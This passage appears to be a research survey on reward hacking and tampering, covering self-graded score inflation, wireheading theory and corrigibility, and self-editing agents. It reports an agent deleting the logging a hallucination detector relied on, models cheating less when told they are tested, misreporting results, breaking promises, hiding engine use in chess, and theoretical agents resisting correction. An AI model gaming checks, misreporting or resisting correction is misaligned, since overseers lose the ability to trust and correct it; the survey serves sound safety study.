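GPT-3.5's overall ratings roughly matched the human ones on the original essays but rose well above them as the revisions continued, and the human ratings fell in the last round. Both sets of ratings kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. When Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate each essay without the earlier conversation, its ratings stayed close to the human ones. The model could therefore judge a single essay reasonably well, but its ratings became unreliable inside the revision loop.

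The gap between model and human ratings appeared when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The amount of text alone doesn't explain this, because some runs with different histories gave one role more context than the shared one-round runs did. Pan and colleagues suggest that shared context leads author and judge to misread the rubric in the same way.

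GPT-4's ratings were also inflated, but less so, and the human ratings rose in its later rounds. Both models are several generations old, so the size of the effect may differ in current models.

Stopping earlier can help. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) compared a model that kept revising its answers with a version that added a judging step and stopped when quality fell. Without the judge, some answers were worse in their fifth version than in their second. The version with the judge won up to 72.5% of head-to-head comparisons. But a judge that has picked up the revising model's mistakes won't stop at the right point, so the judging step should at least use a fresh context.

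### Training that makes errors more convincing

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 models answer school word problems, judge their own answers without a reference answer, and train on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by using an answer format that left little room for reasoning.

After two rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou also did a control run with the same algorithm and data, but rewarded exact matches with the correct answer instead. In that run, accuracy rose by about three points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than one point.

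After training, the model's wrong answers were more likely to pass even when the judge stayed the same. A frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of them before training and 89% afterwards. Adding judges doesn't solve the problem when they all accept the same errors. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that had to agree unanimously still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44%.

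The size of the problem depends on how often the model is wrong. If a is accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and m is the share of right answers it rejects, then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a)·f − a·m

Since f can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a. The same limit could explain the low inflation on film reviews. When Zhou let the 4-billion-parameter model reason in full, its accuracy before training was 84% and the gap after training was only 9 points.

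Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposed one worked much better than adding judges. A judge asked to recompute the solution while looking at the proposed answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but one that had to commit first accepted 1.2%. Training on this stricter judgment kept the acceptance of wrong answers at zero.

This works because a judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. The procedure replaces an opinion about an answer with a check on whether two attempts agree. Like a majority vote, it still accepts a wrong answer that comes from a shared misconception, and it offers no obvious way to judge an essay.

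### Separating the grade from the reward

A designer who wants an agent to grade itself should keep that grade out of the agent's reward. The agent can still report a grade to help people decide which answers to check, while external scores determine its updates. In Africa and Ting's experiment, this removed the inflation caused by rewarding the agent for its own grade, although the summaries still received generous grades.

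Separation has to cover every use of the grade that affects training. Suppose the program doesn't use grades as rewards but keeps only the top-graded half of the answers as training data. This in effect gives a reward of 1 to each kept answer and 0 to the rest. If the grades stay in the training text, the next model also learns to give high grades. Selection alone causes this, without any strategy on the model's part.

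The same care applies when a program rewrites prompts instead of updating parameters. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an optimiser that rewrote the instructions for a model rating code from 1 to 5. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The model stopped producing ratings, so the surrounding program filled in a 3 every time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 was closer to the typical reference rating, so the system adopted the broken prompt.

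In Wahi's later system, one model proposes a change and another reviews it, but neither can apply it. Fixed checks can reject a change that the reviewer approved, and the system keeps a change only if the measured pass rate doesn't fall. But the proposing model remembers the reviewer's objections between retries, so it can still learn to satisfy the reviewer instead of improving the work. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that a new reviewer with no shared history would be safer, though the proposer's memory would remain a risk.

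Keeping a model's self-assigned grades out of its reward may not stop it from inflating them if it can predict how people will use them. If high grades make deployment more likely, a model that favours being deployed has a reason to inflate them. Africa and Ting raise this possibility, along with the influence of grades on human trust and future training data, but their experiment doesn't test it.

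Researchers have begun to test whether models seek reward. OpenAI describes a method that trains two copies of a model on documents implying opposite preferences in the grader, then measures how closely each copy follows the preference it read about. The evidence from this method is mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the reward-seeking effect.

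Other evidence shows that a current model can behave differently when told it is being evaluated. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick, tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was given a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice also found attempts in which Fable 5.2 misreported the numbers its own code used. These results don't show a model inflating grades to secure deployment, but they make it unsafe to assume that the grades a model gives during a test will match those it gives in ordinary use.

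A designer can test whether a model gives higher grades when they affect deployment by having it grade the same labelled answers under two prompts. In one prompt, the designer tells the model that high grades will lead to deployment, and in the other, that nobody will use the grades. If the grades are higher under the first prompt, they shouldn't influence the deployment decision. If they are the same, the model may have ignored or disbelieved the prompts, so the decision should rest on the labels.

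## Deciding what an agent may change about its own reward

A model that grades itself can raise its reward by writing a higher number, but most agents would have to tamper with the reward function, its inputs or the feedback that updates it. Theorists began asking which agents would gain from tampering long before any real system could do it. Whether an agent would gain depends largely on how it values the future, which a designer can partly control.

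### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) placed an imaginary device called the delusion box between an agent and the world. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. The world produces an observation, the box applies the program to it, and the agent receives the result. Initially, the box passes observations through unchanged.

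They considered four idealised agents with unlimited computing power:

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its observations | Shows itself the maximum reward forever |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, judged from its observations | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself something easy to predict |
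| Knowledge-seeking | The number of theories about the world it can rule out | Mostly leaves the box alone, since its own inventions teach it little |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to this, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects from working honestly. Using the box earns more than p, while not using it earns less than p·r̄ + (1 − p). The agent therefore switches to the box, at the latest, when

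p > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work yields an average reward of 0.5, the agent switches by the time p reaches 0.67, and if it yields 0.9, by the time p reaches 0.91. A higher average reward for honest work can delay the switch but doesn't prevent it.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter or delete the agent's program. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box already gets the maximum reward, so all it has left to do is keep its program from being changed. They argue that, in a simplified case, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. They recommend the knowledge-seeking agent to avoid these problems, but few designers want an agent that only learns.

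### Valuing the world instead of the signal

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) traced the problem to agents that define success by their observations, which the box controls. People can care about things they can't currently observe. Hibbard's example is someone who is glad because they believe the dogs are resting in the kitchen, though they can't see or hear them.

Hibbard's agent works in two steps. It first learns a model of the world from its actions and observations. It then computes its utility, a number for how good things are, from the state of the world according to that model:

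u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here h is the agent's history, q is the learned model, and z is a possible history of the world's hidden states. The agent averages over the possible histories because it can't be sure which one is true.

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the world contains a true-or-false variable that takes a new random value every fourth step and keeps it in between. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it leaves the delusion box on, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5. The agent's model includes the effects of the box, so the agent predicts this loss and leaves the box off.

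The argument works only where observing the world improves later decisions. In this example, one observation after each random change is enough, so the agent would lose nothing by using the box on the other three steps. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe. Model-based utility removes the gain from self-deception but doesn't always give the agent a reason to avoid it.

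The designer also has to specify what matters before knowing what the learned model will look like. For example, a utility function about John Smith's health works only if the model contains something that corresponds to John Smith and something that corresponds to health. The model must also be accurate, though the short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

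An agent that takes its utility from human values could also raise that utility by changing the humans. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values people hold at a different time, so that changing the people who live through an outcome would not necessarily raise the outcome's score.

### Learning values from a reward that may be false

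Writing a utility function by hand is hard when the goal is vague or the agent's model is an opaque neural network. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) let the agent learn the function instead. Their agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function and tries to maximise that function rather than the reward.

This isn't enough on its own, because the agent can manufacture evidence for a function that is easy to satisfy. Suppose a chess agent can either lose or reach a neutral position, which is worth 0. It assigns probability 2/3 to the normal rule, under which a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to a strange rule, under which a loss is worth +1. If the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report +1, the report fits only the strange rule. The agent then becomes certain of that rule and values the loss at +1, so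 it prefers this plan to the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter prevent this by comparing two of the agent's beliefs. B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe reward r in state s, including the effects of any rigged sensor. C(r | s) is the probability that r is the true utility of s. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. The rigged loss fails this test, because the agent is certain to observe +1 but gives only a 1/3 chance that a loss is really worth +1. An honest loss passes, but its expected value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3, so the agent chooses the neutral position.

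They prove that for permitted actions, the agent's objective reduces to

V(a) = Σ_{s,u} B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The observed reward no longer appears in what the agent maximizes, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. It can still learn from rewards. In the paper's analogy, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change anyone's belief about whether there is milk in it, but seeing the milk should.

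The result covers a single action followed by a single reward, and the designer must supply beliefs B and C that agree whenever the sensors work. Some distorted sensors also pass the test. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 is allowed in the neutral position, because both rules predict 0 there. Everitt and Hutter also list it as allowed after a loss, but their definition excludes it, because neither rule gives a loss a value of 0. The theorem removes the incentive to distort the reward, but the agent could still distort it by accident.

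They also ran a simulation with 20 states. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state where the sensor reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent's permitted actions led only to states with a working sensor.

### Three ways to value the future

Instead of using a delusion box to change what it observes, an agent might change the function that scores its observations. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical chess agent that finds a bug in its text interface. The agent can type a command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

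They compare three agents. The hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the function it will have then. The ignorant agent uses its present function but assumes that changing itself won't affect its actions. The realistic agent also uses its present function but foresees how the change would affect its actions.

Suppose, for example, that the agent wins 60% of its games when it tries to win and 5% when it moves at random. A win is worth 1, and each game counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. If the agent makes the change during the first game, it still tries to win that game but moves at random from the second game on.

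| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of changing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6.00 | 10.00 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 6.00 | 6.00 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6.00 | 1.05 | Keeps it |

Playing to win forever is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9), or 6. The hedonistic agent expects a score of 1 for every game after the change, whether it wins or not, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The realistic agent expects 0.6 from the first game and 0.9 × 0.05/(1 − 0.9) from the rest, or 1.05 in total.

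Under the original function, the change really is worth 1.05, no matter which agent makes it. The hedonistic agent may foresee every loss and still make the change, because its new function will score losses as 1. The ignorant agent cares about winning but doesn't see that the change would affect its play, so it might make the change by accident.

Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of all three results in the 2016 paper. Suppose the realistic agent considers becoming a successor that would play worse, as judged by its present function, after some observation that might occur. That choice has a strictly lower expected value than staying the same, so an optimal agent rejects it. The same reasoning applies to every later version, so all of them act optimally by the first function. Hibbard had proved a weaker result for agents that change themselves only when they strictly gain.

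The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. It also covers only changes to the function, not to its inputs, so a realistic chess agent might still alter the chess program so that it reports false wins.

### Tracing incentives in a diagram

The realistic agent rejects bad changes to its function, but it would reject good ones too. This matters when people need to correct the reward, a situation Everitt and colleagues studied in 2021. They used causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's decisions can affect its reward. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. Solid arrows point from causes to effects, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides.

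When a user can update the reward function, an action can affect later rewards by two routes:

action → state of the world → reward

action → reward function → reward

The designer wants the agent to use only the first. An agent can gain by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. Such a path makes an incentive possible but does not guarantee one. If every path from that thing to a reward runs through the agent's later decisions, influencing it can help only by giving the agent better information.

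Their running example is a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step, its reward is

θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the correct settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The settings start out reversed by mistake. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects both settings. Two other squares let the agent flip the settings itself.

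An agent that maximises whatever reward it receives sets the values of rocks and diamonds both to +1 and collects everything. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, it receives a reward of 2 per step, but the result is worth 1 − 1 = 0 by the user's standard.

Agents can also gain by influencing the user. Suppose an agent can collect ten rocks or four diamonds a day, and the user currently gives a reward of 1 per diamond and nothing for rocks. An agent that maximises the reward it receives would gain 6 a day by persuading the user to reward rocks instead, at 1 each. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function would try to block that switch, even if the user had good reasons for it, because it would collect no diamonds afterwards.

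### Judging the future by the current function

The second agent in that example uses current-reward-function optimisation, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that rewrite themselves. At time k, the agent evaluates its plans with

Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θ_k) instead of Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Here Sₜ is the state of the world at time t and Θₜ is the reward function at that time. The agent gains nothing by making a future reward function return higher rewards, because it doesn't use that function to evaluate its plans.

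An agent's behaviour can still change after an update. If it has spent an hour moving rocks into the goal area, it may spend the next hour taking them out. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can deal with this when planning.

The first agent takes future updates into account. It predicts that a new reward function would make its later self act differently, so it tries to keep its current one. In the grid, it collects rocks and avoids both the user and the squares that change the settings. It is essentially the realistic agent of 2016.

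The other agent ignores future updates and plans as if its current reward function will guide all its later actions, although each action will actually follow the function in force at the time. It therefore has no reason to avoid the user or flip the settings. In the grid, it lets the user correct it and then collects diamonds. But it also has no reason to seek the user out, so the user can correct it only if they can reach it.

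Some existing algorithms may already differ in whether they take updates into account. Versions of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may naturally do so, while Q-learning, which assumes the best action comes next, may naturally ignore updates.

Both results require the reward function to affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also score only the state of the world, not the future reward function itself. For the agent that considers updates, the function must carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter it just to learn something from the user's reaction.

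### Learning from feedback the agent can't profitably steer

An agent that ignores future updates to its reward function doesn't prepare for them. Everitt and colleagues describe two designs that can plan for such updates without gaining from any particular one.

In direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the user's true reward function, which it doesn't know, and treats what the user says as evidence about it. Changing the evidence doesn't change the true function, so the agent gains only by making the evidence more informative. In the grid, it goes to the user as soon as possible if it considers the user trustworthy. The incentive to seek better evidence can still cause harm, since an agent might interrogate people forcefully to find out what they want.

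Direct learning also depends on the designer's account of how feedback relates to the true reward function. The agent never observes that function, so it can't check the account from its own experience. If the account is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

In the second design, the agent follows the reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. Suppose the safe policy in the grid is to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the function to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Manipulating the real user doesn't change what the user would have chosen under the safe policy. But the agent must be able to learn how the user would have behaved, and it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under that policy.

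Neither design stops an agent from faking the inputs to its reward function. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera. Everitt and colleagues adapt Hibbard's idea by using the agent's beliefs about the world as the input to the reward function. An agent that remembers taping up the pictures doesn't believe the diamonds are there, so the pictures don't increase its reward.

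Retraining can also change which behaviour a fixed reward function rewards. Suppose the belief (0.9, 0.1) means that a diamond is probably in place, and retraining reverses the order of the two numbers. The unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that considers such updates may try to prevent retraining, while one that ignores them has no reason to.

| Design | Incentive it removes | Incentive or risk that remains | What it assumes |
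|---|---|---|---|
| Current function, considering updates | Making the function more generous | Blocking corrections | The function has no outside effects, scores only the world and carries no information about it |
| Current function, ignoring updates | Influencing the function at all | Accidental changes to the function | The function has no outside effects and scores only the world |
| Direct learning | Steering what it learns | Pressing people for information | The designer correctly describes how feedback relates to the true goal |
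| Counterfactual function | Steering the user's updates | Ignoring some real corrections | The agent can predict the user's choices under the safe policy |
| Rewards based on beliefs, ignoring updates | Faking its inputs | Reaching beliefs that the reward function misreads | The function can interpret the agent's beliefs, and observations reveal progress |
| Restricted value reinforcement learning | Faking evidence about values | Accidental distortion | The two sets of beliefs agree when sensors work |

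All six designs deal with tampering. None of them helps if the user sincerely asks for the wrong thing.

### Protecting a goal or correcting it

The agent that looked safest in the chess example is the hardest to correct. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that a realistic agent will resist attempts to fix a badly specified function. It may remove its own ability to learn if learning would change its function. It may also stop exploring, because trying uncertain actions usually lowers its score under its current function.

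The ignorant agent has the opposite strengths. In the 2016 paper, its indifference is a fault because it might damage itself. The agent that ignores updates in the 2021 paper is indifferent in much the same way, which makes it correctable. The choice depends on whether accidental changes or uncorrected mistakes are more dangerous. Early in a project, when the reward probably contains errors and people are watching closely, the correctable agent seems better.

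Everitt and colleagues also suggest an agent that combines learning the user's goals directly with ignoring possible changes to its own learning process. It plans for an uncertain goal but has no reason to stop the user from replacing the learning process if that process goes wrong.

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, applies similar reasoning to agents that could make themselves more capable. Suppose an AI that maximises paper clips builds a stronger system with a copy of its own objective. If each system gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, the two will compete for the same steel, and the new system is stronger. Salib argues that an AI that sees this risk before it knows how to align a successor would avoid improving itself. The argument applies only to an agent that foresees the effects of change and judges them by its present goals. Even then, people could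 still improve an AI that would rather not improve itself.

### Whether trained agents seek reward at all

The theorems above describe agents that maximise a stated quantity. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning need not produce agents that maximise reward. On this view, reward is an event in training that strengthens the computations that led to it.

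Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's habits of recognising rubbish, picking it up and carrying it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it won't necessarily press it, because training never strengthened any thought of doing so. If the robot has come to care about tidying, it has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would train it to press buttons and less rubbish would reach the bin. This is the realistic agent's reasoning, applied to a goal that the robot picked up in training.

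One objection to Turner's view is that training selects agents for high reward. Turner replies that evolution selected people for genetic fitness, yet people don't generally pursue it. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always comes with it, such as rubbish being in the bin when the agent is rewarded for putting it there. Another objection is that some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward. Those proofs assume that the agent explores thoroughly, and Turner answers that no sensible agent in the real world would try everything.

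Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so training should favour that strategy over time. He thought incomplete exploration would prevent this only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which is a very strong condition.

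Another researcher, Steve Byrnes, replied that the reward may only need to match the task well early on. An agent that already values the task and understands its own training could deliberately avoid experiences that would change its values. Lukas Finnveden thought this plausible if reward and task differ only in rare cases, such as when the agent seizes control of the reward, but less plausible if they differ slightly all the time. With human ratings, for example, an agent can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like.

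The disagreement therefore depends partly on the reward. Reward-seeking should be a greater concern with a judge of essays than with a proof checker, because the judge leaves many more small differences to exploit.

Whether an agent comes to seek reward also depends on the algorithm. Turner later limited the essay's claims to policy-gradient methods without a model of the world, which include the group-relative training described earlier. An agent that predicts the reward of each plan and picks the highest is much closer to the agents in the theorems. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already produce thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner hadn't analysed this case in 2022 and has since come to consider reward-seeking more likely, though still not something that reinforcement learning would produce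 by itself.

Much of this debate is irrelevant to agents that grade themselves. A policy-gradient update can strengthen only what the model does in training. A model that would rewrite its reward program once in a billion attempts, on average, has only about a 1% chance of doing so in ten million attempts. But a self-graded model can inflate its grade on every attempt, so training will strengthen its tendency to give high grades whether or not it has any goal concerning reward. The inflation that Africa and Ting measured therefore isn't evidence that their models sought reward.

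## Agents that also write their own tasks, code and tests

People chose the problems for the agents described so far, and usually wrote the scoring programs too. Some newer agents write their own practice problems, and others rewrite the code they run on. Both save human work, but they also give an agent new ways to raise its score. It can practise on questions whose answers are easy to mark wrongly, or change what the scoring program receives.

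### Rewarding the problem writer

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to both write and solve coding problems, starting from a single trivial program and no other data. Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output. The model writes the program and the input, and Python runs them to get the output. To solve a problem, the model has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples. Before accepting a problem, the system checks that the program runs, avoids certain risky software packages and gives the same output twice.

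If s is the solver's average success rate over several attempts, the problem writer's reward is

r = 0 if s is 0 or 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

The idea is that a problem the solver always or never gets right teaches it little. Zhao and colleagues describe the formula as favouring moderate difficulty, but it rewards the writer most for the hardest problems that the solver still sometimes gets right. If the solver succeeds once in eight attempts, the writer's reward is 0.875, and if it succeeds four times, the reward is 0.5.

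Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used two copies of one model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers each one ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the challenger earns

r = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. This reward does peak in the middle. Group-relative training gives a good reason for that. When a share p of the attempts earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average size of the advantages is 2√(p(1 − p)). That is 1 when p is 0.5 but only 0.6 when p is 0.1.

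The more important difference between the two systems is where the correct answer comes from. Absolute Zero gets it from Python, so the answers to harder problems are just as reliable. R-Zero uses the solver's majority vote, so the challenger earns the most for questions that divide the solver. A question with two sensible readings might split the ten answers five and five, which would earn the challenger the full reward even though the question has no single right answer. The question would also pass R-Zero's filter, which keeps only questions where three to seven of the ten answers agree for training the solver.

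Absolute Zero raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics and from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding. Averaged over both subjects, this model gained about 10 points and one twice its size gained about 13, but Llama-3.1-8B gained only about 3. Since Shao and colleagues found that Qwen models can improve a lot even with random rewards, the Llama result is probably a more reliable estimate of what the method itself adds.

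### What happens as the problems get harder

R-Zero's labels became less reliable as its challenger improved. VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling* reports that 79% of the majority-vote answers were right in the first round and 63% by the third, judged against the answers of a stronger language model. Huang and colleagues followed the solver's average score on mathematics tests, in per cent, for one more round:

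| Solver | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion parameters | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

The paper calls the later falls in score a collapse and concludes that it starts later in larger models. But every model finished well above its starting score, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model peaked in round two, only 0.01 points above its round-one score. Incorrect labels are a likely cause of the decline, though the largest solver scored highest in round three, after label accuracy had dropped.

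Training the challenger also accounts for only part of the gains. R-Zero raised an 8-billion-parameter solver's score from 48.6% to 53.7%, but questions from an untrained challenger raised it to 52.1%. For the 4-billion-parameter solver, the untrained challenger's questions produced about a third of the gain.

Performance doesn't always decline within a few rounds. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies a similar loop to models that work with images, and its solver was still improving in the fifth round. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) anchors the loop to human data by giving the challenger a few human-written examples and mixing human problems into the training set. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the challenger and solver, which extends the approach to work that no program can mark but means that the standard of marking also changes during training.

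### Agents that edit their own code

The Gödel machine is a hypothetical program, proposed by Schmidhuber, that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their agent uses a fixed language model and edits the code around it, including its prompts, its tools and the way it organises its work. Each cycle has five steps:

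1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes an improvement.
3. It makes the change in its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, then more if it does well enough.
5. The program adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

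After 80 cycles, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs and feature requests from Python projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. Its score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used to compare agents, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark figure is fairer because the 50 tasks were also used to pick the best agent.

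Tests on unfamiliar work suggest that much of the improvement was real. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its language model with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the original agent using the same model. When the original agent made all the edits in a comparison run, progress levelled off sooner, so the improved agents also seem to have been better at improving themselves. A successor described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search with a measure that covers all of an agent's descendants.

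### A perfect score from a missing marker

Zhang and colleagues also asked the system to correct a fault in its language model. In long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and its result as ordinary text. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. A model that imitated such a log in its own text would tend to copy the markers, so a detector searched the text for them. An agent could earn up to 1 point for avoiding detected hallucinations, and up to 2 if it also used a tool every time it called the model. The final score was the average over three tasks.

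In a run of 150 cycles, one agent scored 1.67 and another scored a perfect 2. The second agent had removed the logging that produced the markers the detector looked for. Its model could still invent tool calls, but the detector would no longer recognise them.

The researchers had hidden the detector from the agents during self-editing, because agents gamed the score more often when they could read the detector. They also kept the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive fixed, ran everything in an isolated environment and set strict time limits. But the agent could still change the code that wrote the markers. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, it tampered with the information its reward function received.

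The score was perfect, so the evidence of this was in the agent's code. The archive records every agent's edits, so a person can compare an agent with its parent and see that the logging is gone. Hiding the scoring code does little to prevent this if the agent can edit the records that code reads. A safer design would have a program outside the agent record each tool call.

### Whether training teaches models to follow the grader

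The missing markers don't show that the agent was trying to cheat, since selection for high scores can keep such an edit by accident. OpenAI and Apollo Research's test with two copies of a model, which vigji repeated on Olmo 3, gives more direct evidence of whether a model follows its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

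They trained copies of each snapshot on invented articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewards one coding style, such as single quotation marks, and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The rival party is necessary because a model that learned only what the grader wants might assume that users want it too. If R is how often a copy uses style f, the measure is

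gap = logit R(grader wants f, rival doesn't) − logit R(rival wants f, grader doesn't)

where logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The gap grew during training, on average over 14 coding tests, whenever the grader was one of the two parties in conflict. It changed much less when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The trend was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on a test of longer programming exercises.

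Højmark and colleagues then replaced the coding styles with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise, with the gap calculated by the same formula:

| Snapshot | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
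|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late snapshot was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so its dishonesty didn't come from believing the grader was lenient. Believing the grader was strict did make it mostly honest. A developer who saw only the 9% rate might conclude that the model valued keeping its word.

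The study measures behaviour, not how much a model reasons about graders. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 snapshots mentioned the grader in their written reasoning in 30% to 32% of attempts. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier OpenAI research that found such reasoning increased over the same training run. Their own result doesn't depend on that finding, since a model can act on a belief without writing it down.

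They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding problems until they learned to edit the test files. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average difference in coding style between the two copies from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the difference rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning to cheat in one way seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

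The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the method extensively before it worked reliably. They warn that a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the set-up failed. The same doubt applies to vigji's negative result for Olmo 3.

### When the instructions are ambiguous

Calling something a reward hack requires knowing what the designer intended, and instructions don't always make that clear. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plays chess against a strong program. According to the prompt, the test measured "your ability to play chess" and only a win would score. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 attempts, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed this in its final output.

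Hoang then looked for a small change that would stop this without forbidding the engine. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to 1 attempt in 10. Astra won one of the ten games and lost nine. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability, so the original result is weaker evidence that Astra knowingly broke a rule.

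A commenter, Brendan Long, replied that this isn't very reassuring in practice. Hoang tried 41 prompts to find wordings that worked, but someone relying on an AI needs to know in advance that it will do what they mean.

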